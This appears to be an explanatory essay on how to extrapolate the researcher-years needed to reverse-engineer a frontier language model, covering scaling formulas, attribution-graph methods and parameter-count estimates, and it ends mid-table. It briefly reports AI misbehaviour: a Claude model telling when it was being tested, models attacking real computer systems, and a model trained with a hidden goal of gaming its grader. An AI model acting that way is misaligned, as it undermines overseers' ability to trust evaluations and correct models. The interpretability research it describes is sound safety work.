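# Estimating the effort to reverse-engineer a frontier AI model: which measure of size should the extrapolation use?

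## What does it mean to extrapolate interpretability effort?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. This work is also called reverse engineering, and Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

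Researchers have spent years reverse-engineering small language models, but nobody has fully reverse-engineered a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. To guess how much effort that would take, people scale up the effort a small model needs, and the answer depends heavily on what they assume the effort grows with.

Researchers can read every number inside a model they have, and can record what each component does on any prompt. But as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out, those numbers are not an explanation, and they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt. The effort goes into turning the numbers into an explanation a person can follow.

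### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation, and its parameters are the numbers in it that are learned in training. Networks have millions to trillions of parameters. According to *Interpreting LM Parameters* (2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, the field has made little progress in understanding how parameters carry out computations.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer has two parts. First, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each token on its own. This network consists of neurons, each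 of which outputs a single number, its activation, which is high when the input matches a pattern the neuron has learned.

Many neurons stand for more than one concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. If every neuron stood for just one concept, they observe, explaining a network would be no harder than describing all its neurons and their connections. Since that isn't the case, researchers mostly work with features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which means a particular combination of many neurons.

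The leading explanation for the muddled neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

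A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. A common way to find one is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation partway through with the saved one. If the model's answer moves towards Paris, that activation matters for recalling the location. Repeating this over many activations shows which parts of the model are involved, but working out what those parts do is a separate job.

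Nanda calls both "feature" and "circuit" fuzzy terms, which is awkward for anyone who wants to count them and put a price on each.

### GPT-2 small

Extrapolations usually start from GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. Thomas's *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives its size as 124,439,808 parameters. About 38.6 million make up the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, and another 0.8 million encode each token's position. The attention heads account for 28.3 million and the feed-forward networks for 56.7 million. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all, and uses 768 numbers to represent each token. Each layer also has 3,072 feed-forward neurons, for a total of 36,864.

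Even the parameter count depends on which parts of the model are included. Nanda lists the same model at 85 million parameters, counting the attention heads and feed-forward networks but not the two tables. Dividing by 85 million instead of 124 million makes the extrapolation's starting size ratio 46% larger.

GPT-2 small became the reference model largely because it is convenient. *Model Selection Guide*, a tutorial for people entering the field, recommends it for learning the basics and for quick experiments because it runs on an ordinary processor, has plenty of tutorials, and already has sparse autoencoders trained for it. The main demonstration for TransformerLens, a widely used software library for studying the internals of language models, uses it too. Researchers also keep choosing it because a new study can build on circuits that earlier ones mapped. In October 2026, *What Survives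 Distillation?* still used GPT-2, comparing it with a compressed six-layer copy and building on two circuits already known from the original.

This doesn't make GPT-2 small representative of a frontier model. For studying how models recall facts, the same tutorial recommends networks with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

### The formula

Most extrapolations, whether or not anyone writes it down, have this form:

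effort for the large model = base effort × (size of large model ÷ size of small model)^exponent

Base effort is the number of researcher-years needed to reverse-engineer the small model, where a researcher-year is 2,000 hours of work by a trained researcher, or one year full time. The scaling variable is whichever measure of size the extrapolation uses. The exponent sets how steeply effort grows with that variable. Effort grows in proportion to the variable if the exponent is 1, and with its square if the exponent is 2.

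In a hypothetical case, a small model takes 10 researcher-years to reverse-engineer. A large model has 1,000 times as many parameters but only 10 times as many layers.

| Scaling variable | Size ratio | Researcher-years, exponent 1 | Researcher-years, exponent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Layers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Every cell uses the same two models and the same base, yet the estimates range from 100 to 10 million researcher-years. Changing the base from 10 to 100 would multiply every estimate by ten but leave the ratios between them unchanged. The base, the variable and the exponent are separate choices, and a good argument for one doesn't support the others.

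An error in the exponent can distort the estimate far more than an error in the base. If the base is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the estimate. But using an exponent of 2 when the true value is 1 multiplies the estimate by the size ratio, which is about a thousand in the parameter row.

The exponent can also be below 1 if what researchers learn about one part of a model, or about one model, saves them work on the next. With an exponent of 0.5, the parameter row gives about 316 researcher-years. Whether to expect such savings depends partly on how much different networks have the same internal parts. To test this, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran five replicas of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point over 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in each. Only 1–5% of neurons did, depending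 on the model. This suggests that a catalogue of neurons would be hard to reuse, though networks could still share features or circuits built from different neurons.

Measuring an exponent directly would require at least two fully explained models of different sizes, and GPT-2 small has not been fully explained.

### The unfinished base

Base effort is supposed to be the work needed to explain the small model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the goal of mechanistic interpretability as completely reverse engineering a model's computations, much as Bereska and Gavves do. By that standard, nobody has explained GPT-2 small, only fragments of it.

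Some of the fragments are behaviours, meaning distinct things the model can do. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) found the circuit that produces three-letter acronyms, and lists earlier work on completing a sentence with the right name and on choosing a number greater than a given one. These explanations have gaps. The name-completion circuit fails the hardest test in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper that introduced it, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the greater-than mechanism as only partially reverse-engineered.

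Other researchers have studied the model part by part. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) names 27 of the 3,072 neurons in the last feed-forward layer and identifies their roles. Ten of them, for instance, suppress wrong candidates for the next word, and five detect structural boundaries in the text. The 27 form a readable routing system, but the knowledge it routes remains entangled across roughly 3,040 other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons their replicas shared usually had clear interpretations. These shared neurons made up 4.16% of the neurons in the GPT-2 small replica, or about 1,500.

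There seems to be no published figure for how much of a whole model these fragments cover. The closest figures are for single components. Researchers get them by replacing a component's output with what their explanation predicts and measuring how much of the model's accuracy at predicting text remains. A score of zero means the model does no better than when the component always outputs its average. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between researchers, one participant's best current example is an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model from repeating earlier words. The explanation recovers 77% of what the head contributes, or 30–40% in a more specific version. For induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and are among the best-known findings in the field, the participants estimate that the textbook description recovers 10–20%.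 *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay in favour of complete reverse engineering, says that the strictest measures give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero".

There is no published figure for the effort either. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100–200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering across the field. Those 100–200 researcher-years per year are spread over many models and methods, and the entry gives no separate figure for GPT-2 small.

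So anyone who needs a base has to guess the researcher-years spent and the share of the model explained, then divide the first by the second. Suppose the guess is 100 researcher-years. If the share is 77%, finishing GPT-2 small takes 130. At 35%, it takes about 290. If the share is the fraction of neurons that Balogh could name, a little under 1%, the total is above 11,000, and if the share is zero, the total is undefined. A figure from one head or one layer shouldn't be applied to the whole model, but the spread shows how much the base can change just because people disagree about what counts as explained.

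A worse problem with the division is that it assumes every percentage point takes the same effort. There are good reasons to doubt that the remainder is no harder than what researchers have already done. Researchers choose tasks they expect to solve, and the name-completion study deliberately picked a simple, clearly defined one. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1*, an attempt to work through the model by hand, starts at the bottom because tokens don't interact before the first attention heads. It predicts that later layers could represent a much larger space of concepts. It also notes that even for the parts people have explained, it is unclear whether they have found everything those parts do.

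One participant in the dialogue also points out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, a far stronger model, on the kind of scale described above, because basic regularities of language earn most of the points. An explanation could therefore score 90% and still leave out whatever makes GPT-4 stronger. By this participant's rough arithmetic, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. The other side replies that the differences that matter may be in a few places, which a partial explanation could happen to cover, and that the test itself may cause some of the missing performance, since swapping out one component disturbs the rest of the network. Both replies are fair and weaken the case for demanding 99%, but neither gives a reason to think that the last ten points take the same effort as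 the first ten.

Suppose that 100 researcher-years have explained half of a model. If effort is proportional to the fraction explained, the whole model will take 200 researcher-years. If each halving of the unexplained part instead takes another 100 researcher-years, reaching 99% will take a total of about 660, and reaching 99.9% about 1,000. Nobody has shown that effort follows either rule, but people use the first without noticing.

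The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because tools improve and patterns found in one place may turn up in others. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports circuits that a person can often fully understand with a day's work, though these come from models trained specially to be simple inside. The essay still treats an interpretable GPT-1 as a goal, with its successor, GPT-2, to follow. Any figure for the base is therefore a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

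At least the same error applies to every extrapolation that starts from the same base. One can hold the base fixed, whatever it is, and compare the scaling variables. The main candidates are these:

- Parameter count: effort grows with the quantity of learned numbers that an explanation has to account for.
- Training cost: effort grows with the computation that went into training, on the view that more training builds more structure to take apart.
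- Number of features: effort grows with how many properties the model represents, multiplied by a unit cost for explaining each one.
- Number of behaviours: effort grows with how many distinct things the model can do, if each needs its own investigation.
- Compositional depth: effort grows with the number of successive steps, across layers or tokens, in which one computation uses the result of another.

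## Is the effort counted per explained output or per explained model?

Before choosing a scaling variable, anyone extrapolating has to decide whether to estimate the effort of explaining one output, such as the last word of one answer, or of explaining the whole model for any input. Researchers can now explain some single outputs in a few hours, but nobody has fully explained a whole model, even GPT-2 small.

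The most useful published figures on hours of effort are for single outputs, and come from two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when a model produced one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

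### Building and reading an attribution graph

One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers go through six steps:

1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward networks. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which works much like a sparse autoencoder but reproduces the outputs of the feed-forward networks. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers train it once per model and reuse it for every prompt.
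2. Fit the substitute to the prompt. The transcoder makes mistakes, so the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between its outputs and the original ones. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head reads from each earlier token) at their original values. The patched version gives exactly the same outputs as Haiku, but only on this prompt.
3. Calculate the arrows. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 2.
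4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of them and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label and group what remains, which is often still hundreds of nodes. A researcher looks at samples of text in which a feature is active, gives it a label, and groups it with others that play the same role on this prompt.
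6. Test the explanation on the original model. The researcher suppresses a group of features, or swaps it for another, and checks whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct path also connects Dallas to Austin, so the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku's output was "Sacramento".

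Most of the human time goes into labelling, grouping and testing. Features that respond to or promote a particular word are easy to label, but the more abstract ones in the middle layers take longer. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

The testing matters because the substitute could reach the right output by a different route from the original. It also matters because many interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The switch to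 Sacramento is much better evidence than a plausible diagram, but Ameisen and colleagues call their own tests "very coarse". They usually change whole groups of features at once, and they report the effect at whichever layer makes it largest.

### Hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained researcher can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Testing can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words.

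Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. If a failed prompt takes as long as a successful one, two hours per prompt means eight hours per satisfying explanation. The actual figure could be lower, because researchers presumably give up early on some hopeless graphs, or higher, because the two hours leave out much of the testing. Lindsey and colleagues also write that even in the successful cases, what they found covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

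A bigger problem for any estimate of effort is that each graph explains a single token. One graph is enough for the Dallas prompt, whose answer is one word. But Bogdan and Macar point out in *Thought anchors* that models that reason in writing before they answer use thousands of tokens. At two hours per token, explaining a 5,000-token answer would take 10,000 hours, or five researcher-years.

Nobody would explain every token separately, since many tokens are predictable and neighbouring tokens share much of their computation. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many nearby tokens, usually with similar connections. Bogdan and Macar suggest treating whole sentences as the unit. If sentences average 20 tokens, the 5,000-token answer has only 250 units to explain, but explaining it sentence by sentence leaves out the features behind each sentence.

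Later tools have made parts of the job faster. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This saves other researchers from writing the software, but they still have to read the graphs.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates some of the reading. Its software measures how each feature responds to prompts that vary a chosen concept, then groups the features that behave alike. On two circuits for recalling capitals, the resulting graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error terms. They averaged 0.53 on the stricter replacement score, which counts only influence that runs through features all the way from the prompt to the output. These scores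 are respectable, since Ameisen and colleagues give 0.80 and 0.61 for one of their example graphs, though on a different model and prompt. But the scores don't measure whether the groups mean what their labels say, and the manual method already did well on prompts about capitals.

The largest speed-up comes from FlashTrace, a method introduced in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. It is over 130 times faster than previous methods at tracing a long answer back to the parts of the prompt that mattered, cutting the computation from hours to seconds. However, the saving is in computing time, and the method identifies words in the prompt, not features inside the model, so two hours per graph remains a reasonable starting figure.

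### From prompts to researcher-years

The conversion is simple:

researcher-years = number of prompts × hours per prompt ÷ 2,000

A million prompts at two hours each take two million hours, or 1,000 researcher-years. The table varies both the number of prompts and the time per prompt. Ten minutes is enough to spot the key mechanisms in a good graph, and eight hours allows for three failed attempts per success.

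| Prompts to explain | 10 minutes each | 2 hours each | 8 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 million | 83 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 83,000 | 1 million | 4 million |

Disagreement over the hours can change the answer by a factor of about 50, but disagreement over the number of prompts can change it by a factor of a million, and the method gives no way to choose that number. Even a million prompts may not be many. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so explaining each sum separately would use up 1% of the million prompts and take 10 researcher-years.

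Researchers could choose how many prompts to explain by deciding how rare a mechanism they need to catch. Suppose they explain 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and find only mechanisms already in the catalogue. They can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one prompt in 1,000 uses any other mechanism. This would take three researcher-years. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts and 3,000 researcher-years. Both figures assume that every graph can be read in full, which is far from true today.

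Model size doesn't appear in the formula, so for a fixed list of prompts it matters only if a larger model's graphs take longer to read. There is a little evidence on this. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders had an average of 88 active features per token in a small 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku. If reading time is proportional to active features, Haiku's graphs take 2.7 times as long to read. But the ratio partly reflects the researchers' settings, because they tuned the transcoders to keep these numbers in the low hundreds, which made the graphs readable.

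Larger models may also be easier to explain in one respect. Anthropic found that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, so an explanation of an English prompt should carry over better to the same prompt in French. Neither result is enough to estimate a scaling exponent, but neither suggests that the hours per prompt grow anywhere near as fast as parameter counts. A larger model can also do more things, which is a reason to explain more prompts, but that reason depends on the model's range of behaviours rather than its size as such.

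### Why explained prompts don't add up to an explained model

Explaining a million prompts would still not explain the model. One reason is that other inputs use other paths. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. The transcoder may be part of the reason, since larger dictionaries tend to split a general feature into several specific ones. The model itself could be using the same mechanism each time, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the overlap they can detect between prompts as a lower bound. Either way, a researcher who has labelled the features behind one "during" completion has to label more for the next.

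Labels can also fail to carry over when the same feature appears again on another prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect is irrelevant to naming the capital, but it could matter on another prompt.

The graphs also show only active features, but an output sometimes depends on a feature being off. Haiku has features, on by default, that lead it to reply that it can't answer a question. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features switch them off. An ordinary graph for a question about Jordan doesn't show this, because it omits the suppressed features. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. To find similar mechanisms elsewhere, a researcher has to guess which comparison will reveal the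 relevant features among tens of millions of inactive ones.

Attention is a more serious omission. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Asked to pick the year in which World War II ended from three options, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph shows that a feature marking the correct answer was active next to that option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap makes the graphs "essentially useless", and more hours of reading wouldn't help in those cases.

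Finally, some of the computation is in the error terms, partly because the dictionary has no feature for some of the model's concepts. When the researchers gave Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

Ameisen and colleagues want a diagram whose units and connections are understandable and hold for every input, but they say their graphs fall short of this. They got closer for addition by studying the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same across prompts. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition problems. In Haiku, most of the connections among such features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for saying a number that ends in 5. A map like this covers all 10,000 sums, while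 covering them with separate graphs would take 10 researcher-years.

There is no figure for how many hours the addition map took. Addition is also about as favourable a case as researchers could pick, because they can check a feature against every possible sum. They still mislabelled some features at first, taking a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, they found most of these fixed connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the same channels, so a feature can have a strong connection to another that is never active at the same time. Such connections don't affect what the model does, but they make the map harder to read. The map also leaves out connections that run through attention heads.

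A whole-model account therefore takes more effort at the start, but it can be reused. Attribution graphs already work like this to some extent, because every graph reuses the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters and a larger dictionary. The human effort of building such a system is harder to estimate. If it took 10 researcher-years, to pick a number purely for illustration, this would add 20 hours per graph when spread over a thousand graphs, but little more than a minute per graph when spread over a million.

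The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts above which a complete account of the model takes less time than separate explanations. Suppose that the account takes 10,000 researcher-years, or 20 million hours, and that looking up an answer in it takes no time. If each separate explanation takes two hours, the totals are equal at 10 million prompts. A developer who wanted to check everything a popular model writes would pass that number, but a team investigating a few hundred incidents would not, and one person could do all of the team's work in a year or two. The account is also useful only for as long as people use the model, unless parts of it apply to the next one.

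### The dispute over complete understanding

In April 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described the goal of interpretability as something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He wrote that recent breakthroughs gave the field a real chance of achieving this. Since then, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned to other priorities.

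The DeepMind team was the first to announce a move away from ambitious reverse engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team now works on problems that bear directly on AI safety, uses test tasks to measure progress, and writes that this approach has already proved more promising. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the decision, gives an example from Anthropic. A Claude model could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. Researchers countered this by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. This simple technique worked better than more complex ones and didn't require a complete account of the model.

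Anthropic's team followed, and Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, explained the change in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had historically aimed to understand models fully, but over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Most of the reasons he gives are about urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading what they write catches fewer problems. Models have also taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and someone has to find out why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Only this last point bears on how much effort complete understanding would take. The others would be good reasons to change course even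 if that effort were moderate.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of understanding models completely. He argues that researchers are finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the model, and that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what the model is actually doing. But those circuits come from models trained to have simple internals, so they don't show that completely understanding an ordinary large model is feasible.

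In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes a different case for optimism. He argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. With later design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them are. If the same is true of language models, researchers could study the original network without a transcoder and its error terms. Cammarata also wants to run experiments "at agentic scale", which could replace many researcher hours with computing time. However, he presents all this as a working hypothesis, and researchers who know what each neuron does would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

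How much understanding is enough depends on what someone wants to show. One good explanation can prove that a mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the software that graded its answers. They found a feature related to this goal that was active in all 100 dialogues they tried. One habit the goal produced was adding an unrequested verse to poems. When they suppressed the feature and similar ones, the chance of the model doing this fell from about 48% to about 12%. They needed only a partial account of the model, although they knew beforehand what to look for.

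Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is much harder, because the mechanism could be in any part that nobody has explained. Lindsey and colleagues write that if they searched a model with their methods and found nothing wrong, this would be only weak evidence that the model is safe. This seems to be the best argument for wanting to explain the whole model, and steering a model past one problem doesn't rebut it.

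Someone on the pragmatic side needs to know how much effort one investigation takes, which they can find without extrapolating to the whole model. A whole-model estimate would mainly help them check the decision to give up on explaining the whole model. The estimate matters a great deal to someone on the ambitious side, because it helps to show whether the plan is feasible and how much of the work AI would have to do. With the 100–200 full-time staff that Shallow Review counts in reverse engineering, 1,000 researcher-years of work would take 5 to 10 years. A million would take 5,000 to 10,000 years, which no realistic amount of hiring would fix. Researchers could distinguish these two cases even with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

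## Does effort grow with parameter count or training cost?

Parameter count is the simplest scaling variable. It is a single number, developers publish it for open-weight models, and a complete account of a model would have to cover every parameter somehow. Training cost is nearly as simple, and it can be compared directly with the cost of explaining the model. In 2020 and 2021, researchers used both measures to judge whether reverse engineering could keep up with the growth of AI models. They reached very different conclusions from the same work on image classifiers.

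### From 50,000 parameters to hundreds of billions

In a 2021 interview, Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, said the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters is four million times as large as that circuit. Olah didn't say how long the circuit had taken to understand, but if every 50,000 parameters took one researcher-year, the whole model would take four million researcher-years.

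Olah was optimistic anyway, because he had noticed that features often become crisper and easier to understand as models improve, whereas weak models tend to mix concepts together. Networks also contain repeated patterns, which made the work on curve-detecting circuits about 50 times simpler. He hoped that researchers would also find larger structures, much as a body has organs as well as cells, and use them to decide where to look closely. Someone worried about manipulation could then study only the parts of a model that deal with social reasoning. He was less keen on having other AI systems do the analysis, because this would combine two immature sets of ideas, but he thought it was a good fallback. He said that having 1,000 people audit models didn't seem "entirely crazy".

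At one researcher-year per 50,000 parameters, those 1,000 people would need 4,000 years for the 200-billion-parameter model. If the fiftyfold saving held throughout the model, they would need 80 years. With 10,000 people, a number the interviewer suggested, it would take eight years. Olah's optimism isn't unreasonable on these numbers, but it assumes that a saving found in one family of circuits applies to a whole language model. Looking only at the parts that matter for safety could save much more but would leave most of the model unexplained.

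### Does every parameter take the same effort?

Multiplying effort by the ratio of two models' parameter counts assumes that every parameter takes the same effort to explain in both models. This assumption has some support. In the discussion beneath Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he would by default estimate difficulty from parameters rather than neurons. A neuron with more inputs has more parameters and is presumably harder to understand.

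Effort per parameter varies widely. Researchers understood a circuit of 50,000 parameters, while a complete model with only 432 remains unexplained. GPT-2 small's token table holds nearly a third of the model's parameters, and there is no reason to expect a row of it to take as much work as the same number of parameters in an attention head.

Many parameters are also redundant. Filan cites a paper showing that networks can learn well when training adjusts far fewer numbers than they have parameters. Suppose, for illustration, that a network has a million parameters, but training adjusts only 1,000 numbers, which a fixed random formula turns into the million parameters. If the network still performs well, its parameters contain only 1,000 numbers' worth of learned information, and the parameter count overstates this a thousandfold.

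That doesn't make the network a thousand times easier to explain. Each of the 1,000 numbers affects all the parameters at once, so a researcher doesn't have fewer parts to study. Shah points out that the trick needs a random formula, and that using fewer neurons doesn't achieve the same thing.

Repetition within a network can reduce the effort needed to understand it. An image network runs the same curve detector at every position in the picture, and a language model applies the same layers to every token. Parameter count already reflects this, because it counts these shared parameters only once. But it counts the parameters of near-copies separately, even though someone who understands a detector for curves at one angle largely understands the detectors for other angles.

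Filan argues that laptop makers understand laptops well enough because they understand the main subsystems and how these fit together. Nobody has to understand every logic gate individually, and no single person has to understand every subsystem, so the effort of understanding a laptop doesn't grow in proportion to its number of gates. Shah, who had brought up laptops as an example of how hard such understanding is, eventually withdrew the example. But he had also pointed out that engineers design laptops to be understood and write good teaching materials about them, and neither is true of neural networks. Researchers would have to find a network's subsystems before these could save any work.

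### Facts and skills

The best argument for parameter count comes from research on how much models know. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions, ranging from very easy ones to questions about obscure researchers and the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameter count added about 16 percentage points to the score. Parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models showed no statistically significant improvement over older ones of the same size.

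This makes sense, because a model can't derive a university's founding year from other facts, so it has to store it. According to earlier research that Li cites, language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could store up to 31 megabytes of facts, and a model with 4.7 trillion parameters could store about 1.2 terabytes. If a complete account of a model has to list every fact the model stores, the account's length could well grow in proportion to parameter count.

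A longer list doesn't necessarily take more effort, though. If researchers understood in general how a model stores and looks up facts, software could compile the list without anyone studying each entry. Most of the human effort would probably go into understanding skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and parameter count is a poor guide to those. Li cites an estimate, known as the Densing Law, that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. On common tests, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion.

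The exact rate of improvement is doubtful. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) call the research behind the Densing Law "very suspect", but they agree that models of a given size have improved at tasks like coding, often dramatically. An extrapolation from parameter count gives the same estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 as for one from 2026, although the newer model can do much more.

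### Which parameters count in a mixture of experts?

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many, called experts. A small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Such a model might have a trillion parameters in total but use only 50 billion for any one token. Using the total in the formula instead of the 50 billion active parameters makes the effort estimate 20 times as large if the exponent is 1, and 400 times as large if it is 2.

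Total parameter count is a better measure than active parameter count for explaining a whole mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts. Li's data on factual knowledge support this choice, since total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores among the 41 mixture-of-experts models and active parameters for 41%. To explain a single output, a researcher can ignore the experts the router didn't pick, but would still have to explain why it picked the ones it did.

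### Nobody outside the labs knows the size of a frontier model

Parameter count would be hard to use as the scaling variable even if it were the right one, because the leading developers don't publish it. Outsiders can estimate it from a model's speed and the price of access, but the estimate also depends on the hardware and software that run the model. According to Li, this method can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

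Li's paper proposes estimating size from knowledge instead. The method has three steps:

1. Ask many open-weight models the same factual questions, and fit a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their parameter counts.
2. Ask a closed model the same questions.
3. Read off the size at which the line gives the closed model's score.

Because the line is logarithmic, a small difference in score changes the estimated size a lot. At 16 points per tenfold increase in size, five extra points roughly double the estimate.

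The first version of the paper, in April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis and found two errors that mattered, one of them in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models, which guess a lot, could get negative scores on the harder groups of questions. According to the paper, these negative scores were left unchanged, but the code raised them to zero. With this floor, models under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 overall and those over 500 billion about 0.57. Without it, they scored about −0.39 and 0.51. Removing the floor spreads the same difference in size over a much wider range of scores, so a few extra points at the top imply far fewer extra parameters.

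The other error was in the questions. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was Greenland, but Alaska and the Antarctic also have Cape Simpsons. Correcting both errors reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan don't present this as the true size. They think the change shows how unreliable the method is in its current form, though they like the idea behind it.

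Li accepted the criticism and showed that the estimate for GPT-5.5 could range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and the choice of comparison models. The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. Its estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval that includes both earlier figures.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | Multiple of GPT-2 small |
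| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, first version | 9.7 trillion | 78,000 |
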